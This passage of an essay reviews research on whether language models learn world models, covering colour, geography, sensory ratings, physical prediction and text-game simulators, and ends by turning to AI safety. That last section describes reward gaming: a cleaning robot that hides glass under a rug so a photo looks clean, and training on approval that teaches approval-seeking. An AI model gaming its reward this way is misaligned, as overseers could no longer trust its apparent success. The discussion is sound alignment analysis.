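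A second experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Marjieh and colleagues gave the models codes for 330 colours and asked them to choose a name for each in English or in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). In Russian, GPT-4 mostly chose *goluboy* for 33 of the colours and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers mostly chose *goluboy* for 26 and *siniy* for 29. Arithmetic on the codes can't produce a boundary that exists in one language and not the other, so the model must have learned from text which colours each word covers. But its English names agreed less closely with English speakers' names (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) than separate groups of English speakers agreed with each other (0.73 to 0.75). It also used "turquoise" for three times as many colours as people did.

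### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen colours also learn about them from what others say. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite several studies in which people born blind or partially sighted responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

A 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, shows that language conveys general principles about colour better than the colours of particular objects. Blind participants agreed less with sighted ones about what colour particular objects are, but they gave similar explanations of why objects have their colours. They also made similar predictions about which kinds of object come in a consistent colour, even for objects the researchers had made up. The difference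 may arise because sighted people seldom mention a familiar object's colour, while the general principles come up in many conversations.

These findings count against LeCun's byte comparison, since a child born blind receives none of the 10^14 bytes. But the findings don't show that text would be enough for a machine. Blind people touch objects, hear them and move among them, and Xu and colleagues note that touch and bodily sensations are correlated with visual knowledge. A blind child can also ask questions, and learns from far less language than GPT-3, whose training text Xu and colleagues estimate is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading. The studies show that people can learn how colours relate without seeing them, but nobody has studied a person who lacks all senses.

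### Places and dates

Location is easier to test than colour because everyone agrees on the right answer. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures. They fitted linear probes to the model's internal numbers at the last token of each name to predict the place's coordinates or the year the person died. According to Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for years on names they hadn't been fitted to. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

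#### Why counting words gives a rough map

Li and colleagues single out this result as one that may not meet their "learned" condition, because the map may already be present in co-occurrence statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how the map gets into those statistics. Words for nearby places or times tend to occur together, and how often they do depends mostly on how far apart the places or times are.

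The months of the year are the simplest case. A standard measure of how strongly two words attract each other is

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding both words near each other, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose that the PMI of two months depends only on how many months apart they are, so that January goes with February as strongly as June goes with July. If neighbouring months attract each other most, the main patterns in the table of PMI values are then two smooth waves, and they give month number m the coordinates

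cos(2πm / 12) and sin(2πm / 12)

Plotted this way, the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, although nothing in the calculation refers to seasons or the Earth's orbit. Historical dates form a curved line, and places form a curved sheet. The paper finds these shapes both in simple word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, and in large language models.

#### Testing the map against fixed word lists

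Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with word embeddings in place of a language model. To represent "New York", for example, one can average the fixed lists of numbers for "New" and "York". A linear probe can then predict coordinates from the average, although no network has processed the name. Another set of embeddings, Wikipedia2Vec, has a separate list for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have different lists.

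| Representation of the name | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical error (km) | R² for year of death | Typical error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word lists (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Fixed list for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

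The fixed lists for Wikipedia articles do about as well as Pythia on coordinates and about as well as Llama-2 on dates. They can depend on quite indirect clues. Barenholtz found that names of places further east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while names of places further west tend to be closer to words for American universities.

A probe can also get a high R² from knowing only which country each place is in. Guessing the average position of that country's places every time would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Barenholtz therefore checked whether the probes also put places in the right order within a country. For Llama-2, the correlation with the true order was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For the order of people's deaths within a century, the correlation was no higher than 0.14 with any representation. When Barenholtz left out a whole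 continent while fitting the probe, its predictions for that continent's places were worse than guessing the average, whichever representation it used.

These results weaken the evidence for a detailed internal map, but some of Barenholtz's other figures strengthen it. Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the error from the fixed Wikipedia lists. After Barenholtz removed everything that revealed the country from Llama-2's internal numbers, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. So the model does contain finer geography, which the first probe missed because sorting places into countries reduced its error most. Also removing what the fixed lists could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. The failure on new continents may simply mean that the map is a curved sheet, in which case a straight-line rule fitted to one part would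 go wrong on another.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used a few example texts or names to define a direction in a model's output embeddings, without fitting a probe. Ranking other items by their position along that direction recovered meaningful chronological and geographic order. The structure therefore doesn't come from a powerful probe, but it could still come from co-occurrence.

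The co-occurrence objection is a good reply to anyone who takes a successful probe as proof that a network has worked out a map. But it doesn't support LeCun's position, because if counting words can place a city in roughly the right part of the globe, text contains plenty of information about geography. It is still unclear whether the network does more with that information than word counting does, and Barenholtz notes that comparing representations can't settle this. Settling it takes interventions like those on the Manhattan model, where researchers changed the taxi's position and the next turn changed with it.

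### Touch, smell and movement

Geography may be an easy subject for a text-only model, since people can know where a city is without having been there. Xu and colleagues tested a range of harder subjects, using two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, excitement, size and how easy something is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience the thing a word stands for through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, a participant might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or by moving their torso.

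The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and compared the ratings for about 4,400 words. They had to change one phrase, asking what human beings experience instead of what "you" experience, because the original wording produced replies that the models had no body.

GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. GPT-3.5, trained only on text, reached 0.90 for pleasantness. For each model and each quality, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model's ratings matched an individual participant's measurably less closely than two participants' ratings matched each other.

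| Kind of quality | All four models: no measurable shortfall | GPT-4: no measurable shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models' agreement with people falls from general qualities to senses to actions, but not evenly. Another test compared how models and people arrange words relative to one another, for example whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". In the two GPT models, agreement was only about 0.02 lower for senses than for general qualities, but about 0.21 lower for actions. In the two Google models, it was 0.22 to 0.23 lower for both, with no significant difference between senses and actions.

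GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people's ratings link most closely to vision. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between qualities, and for 26% in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped. The evidence is only suggestive, because the newer models also differed in other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour. In their commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see language models as a tool for separating what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses.

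#### Missing knowledge or poor ratings?

A low correlation could mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it is bad at expressing it as a rating. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The match between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When they trained it on Dutch ratings instead, the match on English words rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

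A model can't learn from ratings of one set of words how people experience other words, in another language, unless it already represents how the words are related. The model probably had much of the knowledge before the extra training, which taught it how to use that knowledge. Some of the knowledge may have come from images, because GPT-4o-mini is not a text-only model. The training barely helped when the researchers presented the human judgements as questions and answers instead of ratings.

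*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models come closer to people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense, but they all still differ from people more than people differ from one another.

More recent models have the same difficulty using what they know. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each, a task psychologists had earlier given to people. They sorted the answers into four types: senses and actions, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They then checked whether the models used each type for the same words as people did. The average correlation was 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6, and no model exceeded 0.38. Two groups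 of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models did no better, and training on images did not close the gap.

But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly to rate nouns on qualities such as colour, taste and touch, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in two Gemma 3 models that track these qualities, and strengthening the features made the models' output mention them more often. The models seem to encode whether a word has to do with touch or emotion, but their output leaves this out where a person would mention it.

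Co-occurrence also complicates the evidence from inside the models here. Barenholtz re-examined a 2026 study that found a "pain" direction in 25 language models. Sentences about pain scored higher on this direction than sentences about something else, such as fear or a harmless sensation, in 91% to 100% of comparisons. With averages of fixed word lists, the pain sentence scored higher in 85% to 88% of comparisons, so most of the distinction could be made from word choice.

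Even perfect ratings would show only that a model knows what people associate with a word. A model could learn from text that people use their hands with a glass without learning how hard to grip it. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements, which would make them hard to learn about from text. Their results fit the weaker form of LeCun's claim, that language models lack knowledge of the parts of the physical world that people don't describe. But GPT-4's ratings for touch and vision agreed with people's about as closely as people's ratings agree with each other, which doesn't fit the stronger form.

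### Learning to see from text

If text carries information about how things look, a model trained on more text should learn more easily from images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to the same image encoder and gave them all the same visual training, which used 1 million captioned images and 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of them with images. Models trained on more text generally answered questions about images better. Since the visual training was the same, the advantage must have come from the text.

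Han and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, each totalling 30 billion tokens, to find out which kinds of text help. Descriptions of objects, colours and positions helped a little, but the benefit soon levelled off. Text that contains reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it made up about three-quarters of the total. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, but the differences were small. Average accuracy ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across the 24 mixtures in this search.

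Han and colleagues conclude that text provides two separate abilities, reasoning and perception. Reasoning transfers to images whichever encoder the model uses. Perception, such as noticing a small object or reading a chart, depends more on the encoder and the visual training. When they removed the training examples aimed at perception, scores on perception tasks fell the most. Varied web pages worked best for improving perception, especially of small objects, and no specialised kind of text improved it consistently.

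In these experiments, text contributed mostly reasoning ability to vision, and much less knowledge of how things look. Some visual knowledge does come from text. Han and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote programs that draw objects and scenes, and vision models trained on the resulting pictures could then recognise things in real photographs. Results from the image tests need careful interpretation, because models can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the question's wording alone. All the tests used still images, so they did not measure knowledge of how objects move.

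### Do text and image models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious explanation of such results in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They reason that because text and images come from the same world, models trained on either should develop more similar representations as they become larger and learn from more varied data. Levine uses Plato's cave to argue that language models have access only to shadows of human thought, but Huh and colleagues use it to argue that a good enough model could work out what the world behind its data is like.

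The usual test takes a set of images with captions. An image model represents the images, and a language model represents the captions. For each pair i, the researchers find the k images nearest to its image, and the k captions nearest to its caption, and count how many pairs appear on both lists:

alignment = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

With k = 20, an alignment of 0.2 would mean that the two models share four of an item's 20 nearest neighbours on average. A photo of a broken glass might have other broken glasses as neighbours in both models. The comparison uses only which items are close together, so it doesn't require translating one model's numbers into the other's.

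Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned more closely with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score was noise or a real difference in what the models represent. Han and colleagues used the same measure on their own models and found that alignment generally rose as they added reasoning text to the training data, but fell again when they trained models only on such text. They suggest that models trained only on reasoning text learn abstract structure but lack the words to connect it to things in pictures.

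The image models in that comparison also weaken the claim that vision and language models converge independently. Han and colleagues averaged the scores for three image models. CLIP learned from images with captions, another learned to assign images to categories that people had named, and only DINOv2 learned from images without words. Captions add a further bias because they mention what a person thought worth mentioning. Two models could agree on those things and still differ on everything the writer left out, such as how far a glass is from the edge of a table.

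Similar training data can also make models agree with one another without making their answers more accurate or more human. In the experiment with abstract nouns, models from different companies gave answers much more like one another's than like people's. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the models' training texts and methods overlap.

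## Predicting what physical actions will do

A model can learn from text that glass is brittle and that people hold cups in their hands, yet be unable to predict what will happen when somebody pushes a table. That prediction requires a transition model, the part of a world model that deals with actions. LeCun was denying that language models have one when he said in 2026 that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He made a similar claim in 2022, with an example that anyone can try on a model.

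### The object on the pushed table

In a 2022 interview with Fridman, *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, LeCun imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. People know that the object will move too, because it is sitting on the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it. A model that has read that things move when people push them would still have to work out that pushing the table also moves the object on it.

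*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series about the pace of AI progress, lists this among the sceptical predictions that turned out wrong. Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-4 could reason about such interactions "with ease" a year later, though he doesn't reproduce an answer. The claim is plausible, since newer models do well on harder questions of the same kind.

Even so, GPT-4 isn't a text-only model, and later models may have been trained on a transcript of the interview, which contains the answer. LeCun's premise was doubtful anyway. Writers seldom explain that objects move with the table under them, but they often mention waiters carrying trays of drinks, or cups that slide when a train brakes. A network could learn the rule from many such passages even if none of them states it.

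The rule also has limits. Friction can only accelerate an object up to a certain rate, so the object stays in place on the table as long as

a ≤ μg

where a is the acceleration of the table, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the coefficient of friction between the two surfaces. If μ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared. A phone on a gently pushed table stays where it is, but if someone yanks the table, the phone slides. A marble rolls even after a gentle push, and a lamp hanging above the table doesn't move at all. A model that had memorised LeCun's answer would get the phone right and could get all the others wrong. One correct answer therefore reveals very little, and a useful test has to change the details.

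### Tests in words

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday scenes with small changes of this kind. Each item describes a scene with one word missing, and the participant picks the more likely of two words, so guessing would score 50%. In one item, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table, so it gets colder even though Ali turns on the stove.

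People averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. DeepSeek-R1's score matters most here because it is a text-only model, though it was also trained with reinforcement learning. It predicted the results of simple physical actions better than the people in the study did, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that language models are "completely helpless" in the physical world.

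Such predictions can be fragile. In two categories where the action has its usual effect, people scored 92% and 88%. When a small change removed that effect, they scored 79% and 70%. Many of the models also got the soup on the stove right but the soup on the table wrong. People and models were nearly always right that Ali must be outside the wagon if he pushes on it and it moves. But when Ali was *in* the wagon and pushed on it, most wrongly chose the answer that the wagon moves.

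People make these errors too, and nobody concludes that they know nothing about wagons. This weakens the argument, often made by critics of language models, that such errors prove a model has no world model and only matches patterns. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors well, because in a second group of 70 people, those who saw an item again after getting it wrong tended to repeat the mistake, and some defended it.

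Studdiford and Lupyan also found internal units that respond to the particular content of a scene, such as the stove, and others that respond to its causal structure. When they disturbed both kinds, they found that the content units were mainly responsible for the similarity between the models' answers and people's. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. However, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resemble people less than some weaker models do, so this finding doesn't explain how those two models get more answers right.

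### Tests with images and video

With images and video, a model must also find the objects before it can predict what a push will do.

| Test | Input | Model scores (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cause and effect (2026) | Text | GPT-5.2: 87; DeepSeek-R1: 90 | 71 |
| IntPhys 2 (2025) | Video | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 55.6 | 96.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on both tests. The best models beat people when somebody had already described the scene in words, but a model that had to find the objects in a video itself scored only slightly above chance. This fits LeCun's point about abstraction, although the table doesn't measure the effect of the input alone, because the models also differ in age and the questions differ in difficulty.

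Other work from 2025 found similar weaknesses. Chow, Mao and colleagues built PhysBench, a set of 10,002 questions combining text with images or video, and concluded that models that process both text and visual input have an extremely limited grasp of physical phenomena. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, Chen (2025) reports that such models often fail at basic spatial tasks such as estimating distances. Adding three-dimensional spatial reasoning to a model improved its estimates, but Chen came to think that the form of the output was a deeper problem, because words are poorly suited to expressing the continuous changes in position and force that a robot has to produce. A model might therefore correctly predict that a cup will tip over but be unable to express the movement that would catch it.

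These findings predate the frontier systems of late 2026, so they can't settle what current models can see.

### Language models as simulators

Choosing between "warmer" and "colder" requires only a small part of a transition model, while a simulator has to predict the complete next state, including everything that stays the same.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday tasks and simple science. They wrote each state as a list of objects and their properties, such as whether a tap is on and how warm the water is. GPT-4 received the list and an action, usually with the rules of the game, and had to write the next list. The researchers divided each prediction into two steps:

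s_act = F_act(c, s, a)

s′ = F_env(c, s_act)

Here c is the description of the game, s is the current state and a is the action. The first step gives the direct effect of the action, so turning on a tap changes the tap to "on". The second step gives what happens next in the environment, so the cup in the sink fills with water.

When something changed, GPT-4 predicted the direct effect correctly in at most 77.1% of cases and the environment's response in at most 49.7%. When it predicted both at once, it was right in at most 59.9%. Its errors were concentrated on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. Wang and colleagues calculated that a simulator that is 59.9% accurate per step would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. Four of the researchers tried the task and scored 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4, but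 they used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst at predicting direct effects.

#### Training on records of actions

GPT-4 had no special training for these games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such training helps in *From Word to World*. They trained two text-only models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on records of an agent acting in five text environments. The agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. Each trained model reads the actions and results so far and has to write the next result.

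| Environment | What the agent does | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples (%) | Trained 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | School science experiments | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

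The scores count only exact matches, so a correct prediction worded differently counts as an error. This makes the untrained models look worse than they are. GPT-5 scored 13.1% on SciWorld without examples and 49.4% with three. Three examples could hardly have taught it how the laboratory works, so it probably learned mainly how to word its answers.

At 98.6% per step, a simulator would get ten steps in a row right about 87% of the time if its errors were independent. Li and colleagues tested long sequences more directly by having seven agents attempt tasks inside the simulator, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. Dividing the success rate of the replays by the agents' usual success rate there gives a ratio that should be close to 1 for a good simulator. The average was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld. In ALFWorld, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5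 completed 82% of the tasks in the real environment and 76% in the simulator. Replaying its simulator actions in the real environment also completed 76%.

These averages include some bad failures. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, completed every TextWorld task in the simulator, but only 69% of the replays worked in the real game. The simulator must have accepted some actions that the real game rejects, or given the wrong results for others.

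In WebShop, the average ratio was only 0.67 because the simulator has to make up the results of each search, and a particular shop's stock can't be predicted from general knowledge about shopping. When the simulation began with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Similarly, a good transition model can predict from a short description that a glass will break, but it would need to observe the scene to predict where the shards will land.

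#### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar behaviour

Agents succeeded about as often in the household simulator as in the real environment, even when Li and colleagues changed the layout or introduced new types of room. The model therefore can't simply have memorised the houses in its training data.

Unfamiliar behaviour caused more trouble. The training records came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents often do things that GPT-4o wouldn't. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared training on 4,000 records from GPT-4o with training on 4,000 from four different agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, was 0.49 with the GPT-4o records and 0.81 with the mixed ones. A model learns what an action does only if somebody in the data takes it, and random walks taught a model the map of Manhattan better than efficient routes did for much the same reason.

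Ordinary text has this problem too, because people seldom write about the many dull things someone could do in a kitchen but never does.

#### Looking before buying

A purchase in WebShop ends the task and can't be undone. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. But with up to fifty, GPT-4-turbo reached only 25.6%, perhaps because the repeated checks changed how it behaved afterwards. Simulated experience was also useful for training. In SciWorld, a small agent trained on 1,000 successful episodes from the simulator did about as well as one trained on 1,000 from the real environment.

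In these experiments, one language model predicted the consequences of another's actions well enough to improve the other model's decisions. LeCun's claim that language models can't do this at all is therefore wrong for environments that people have described in words. But ALFWorld and SciWorld are computer simulations. A pot of water heats up the way the programmer decided it should, and the text mentions every property that matters. Most of the accuracy also came from tens of thousands of records that pair actions with results, and novels and web pages rarely pair them so systematically.

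### What reinforcement learning adds

In next-token prediction, the correct answer is whatever the author wrote. Reinforcement learning replaces the author with a score. A simple version changes the network's internal numbers θ in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log p(answer)

where R is the score, b is the average score of several attempts at the same problem, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction of change that makes this answer more probable. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts to predict what a falling object will do in a simulated room, and that two are right. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is 0.25. Each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75, which makes it more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.25, which makes it less likely. It makes no difference how often writers have put "shattered" after "glass", because the simulation decides which answer is right.

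*RLVR-World* (2025) applied this method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same games as Wang and colleagues. Compared with ordinary training on correct answers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points when the action changed nothing and by 8.9 points when it changed something. The model came close to GPT-4 overall but was still less accurate when the action changed something. Most of the gain was therefore in recognising when an action has no effect, which is useful in a simulator but requires little knowledge of physics.

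In the 2022 interview, LeCun objected that reinforcement learning teaches very little per attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. In his example, a system without a model of the world would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to, while a person can foresee the fall. The objection is much weaker for a network that has already learned from text, because it may already give some probability to the right answer. If it does, a few bits are enough to make that answer the usual one.

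Reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily teach a model to predict. It rewards actions that lead to success, so an agent can learn which actions work without learning what each one does. Li and colleagues found that agents were more successful in ALFWorld and SciWorld if they were trained to predict the environment's responses before reinforcement learning than if they were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

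In the same interview, LeCun said that a system can learn what actions cause by watching others act, including people. This supports learning from text more than he seems to have intended, because much of what people write describes what somebody did and what happened next. Reinforcement learning can fill some of the gaps in those accounts, but only for the environments the model trains in.

### Long software tasks

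In November 2026, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It measures models by how long a skilled person would need for tasks they complete half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. On new tasks with checkable answers, the figure is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

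LeCun told Gamble that predicting the consequences of actions is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". If language models couldn't do this at all, they would be unlikely to complete a task that takes a person several days. A programmer who changes one part of a large program has to anticipate how that will affect the rest, and so does a model.

But an agent can also succeed by noticing its mistakes and correcting them. Suppose it makes 500 edits, each with a 1% chance of breaking something in a way it didn't foresee. It would make all 500 without a break only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). If a test suite caught every break, the agent could repair each one and finish. So we can't tell from the length of a task how much the agent predicted and how much it found out by trying. Researchers could separate the two by having agents write down the result they expect from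 each command before running it, then comparing that with the actual result.

LeCun would probably reply that a model that succeeds on half of the tasks isn't reliable, and that code is one of his exceptions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a conference in Paris in July, he again called language models useful but denied that they would lead to real intelligence. METR's results count strongly against a general inability to predict consequences. They bear only indirectly on physical actions, many of which, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone the way an edit to a file can.

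### Robots with language models inside

Many of the most capable general-purpose robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots that people control remotely. Levine's company built its robots this way. He says they can attempt to clean an unfamiliar kitchen, a task well beyond the single, rehearsed movements of most earlier robots.

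A robot model's language component helps most with interpreting instructions and identifying the objects they concern. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2, built on models trained on text and images from the web, succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which had learned mainly from robot recordings. RT-2 was also far larger and trained on many more images, so we can't credit the whole difference to text. It learned how to move its arm from robot recordings, not from web text.

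Gamble, whose firm invests in LeCun's company, describes two limits of these models. The best recordings come from people operating real robots, so the number a developer can collect depends on how many robots and skilled operators it has. What a model learns also tends to depend on the robot's body, so a model trained on one arm often needs a lot of adaptation to work on another. She thinks a model of how objects fall and liquids flow would avoid both problems, because these facts are the same for every robot.

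A vision-language-action model can produce a movement directly from an image without predicting what the movement will do. A robot could therefore load a dishwasher perfectly without having a transition model, just as a person can catch a ball without calculating its path.

LeCun prefers planning with a transition model, a method that he told Fridman engineers have used for rockets since the 1960s. V-JEPA 2, whose network first learned from internet video by predicting learned features, controls a robot arm in this way:

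1. The encoder turns the camera's current image and a picture of the goal into features.
2. The planner proposes many short sequences of movements.
3. The predictor estimates the features that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner picks the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal.
5. The arm carries out the first movement, and the process starts again with a new image.

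According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the system picked up and placed objects in two laboratories without training on data from the robots there. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% with unfamiliar objects. These results are direct evidence that the system can predict how actions change the physical world, because the robot chooses its movements by predicting their effects.

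The tasks were much simpler than cleaning a kitchen, though. V-JEPA 2 plans slowly and needs a picture of the goal, whereas a vision-language-action model can work from a written request. A robot could combine the two approaches. A language model could set the order of the steps, such as putting the glasses in the dishwasher before the plates, and a planner like the one in V-JEPA 2 could compute how to move each glass.

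V-JEPA 2 also couldn't plan after training on video alone. It had learned a good deal about how scenes change, but not what a command to the robot arm would do. It learned that from the robot recordings, which included the arm's movements.

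## What the dispute changes for AI safety

V-JEPA 2 takes its goal as a picture, which works for moving a cup but can't express "clear up the broken glass without hurting anyone". To follow that instruction, a robot would need internal representations of glass, people and injury, and its developers would need to know where to find them. A text-trained network's data includes words for all three concepts, while a network trained on video might learn different concepts.

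### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that both networks would end up with much the same concepts. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
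2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many different kinds of learning system arrive at roughly the same summaries.

We can write the first claim as

P(y | x, s) = P(y | s)

Here x is the position of every molecule in a glass, s is a summary such as "an intact glass near the edge of the table", and y is an event elsewhere, such as whether someone in the next room hears a crash. Once you know s, knowing x doesn't help you predict y. If a hairline crack determines whether the glass breaks, the summary has to include the crack.

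Wentworth gives chaos as one reason to expect such summaries. When balls bounce in a box, a tiny uncertainty about their positions grows until we can't tell where any of them is. Their number, total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these remain useful for prediction. The ideal gas law, LeCun's example of an abstraction, works for the same reason.

If all three claims are true, a network would learn much the same concepts from text as from cameras. If the third is false, a text-trained network could still have human categories, because people chose the words it learned from, while a video-trained network might rely on categories for which people have no words. Agreement between language models and people is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. Networks that learn from raw sensory data provide a better test, and the early evidence is mixed. For example, LeWorldModel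 was disrupted by a new background colour that a person would have ignored.

Wentworth proposed computing the right summaries directly from simulations, then checking whether networks trained in the same simulated worlds learn them. He wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer" that would find the natural concepts in any environment. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed review of this research, formally proves several of its theoretical results but criticises its progress and relevance to alignment.

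### Having a concept and acting on it

A model can predict well without developers being able to find a given concept inside it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values in some sense, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will have a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training will make a system act on that representation, which makes the overall chance about 10%.

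The second figure is low because developers have to train the system on data about what people want, and that data is only a proxy for people's values. Suppose they reward a cleaning robot whenever someone looks at a photo of the floor and sees no glass. The robot may already represent "no glass on the floor", and acting on that would usually earn the reward. But acting on "no glass in the photo" would earn it more reliably, because the robot could also hide the shards under the rug. Wentworth hopes the data might be too noisy for a system to learn such tricks but good enough to point to the real concept, though he accepts that such data may not exist. Trial and error could make the problem worse, because developers who keep whatever seems to work will also keep systems that only appear to work.

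Training on text could make this problem harder as well as easier. A network that has read millions of opinions probably represents what is good for people, but it also represents what people say and approve of. Approval ratings match what people say and approve of more closely than what is good for them, so training on the ratings may teach the network to seek approval.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction in *Munk AI debate* (2023), a commentary on a public debate that included LeCun. He divides common sense into facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it is wrong to murder a friend for their belongings. A sociopath can know the norms without being motivated to follow them, and Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers find new technical ideas to prevent it. So even a language model with entirely human concepts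 would still need the right goals.

### Safety by design

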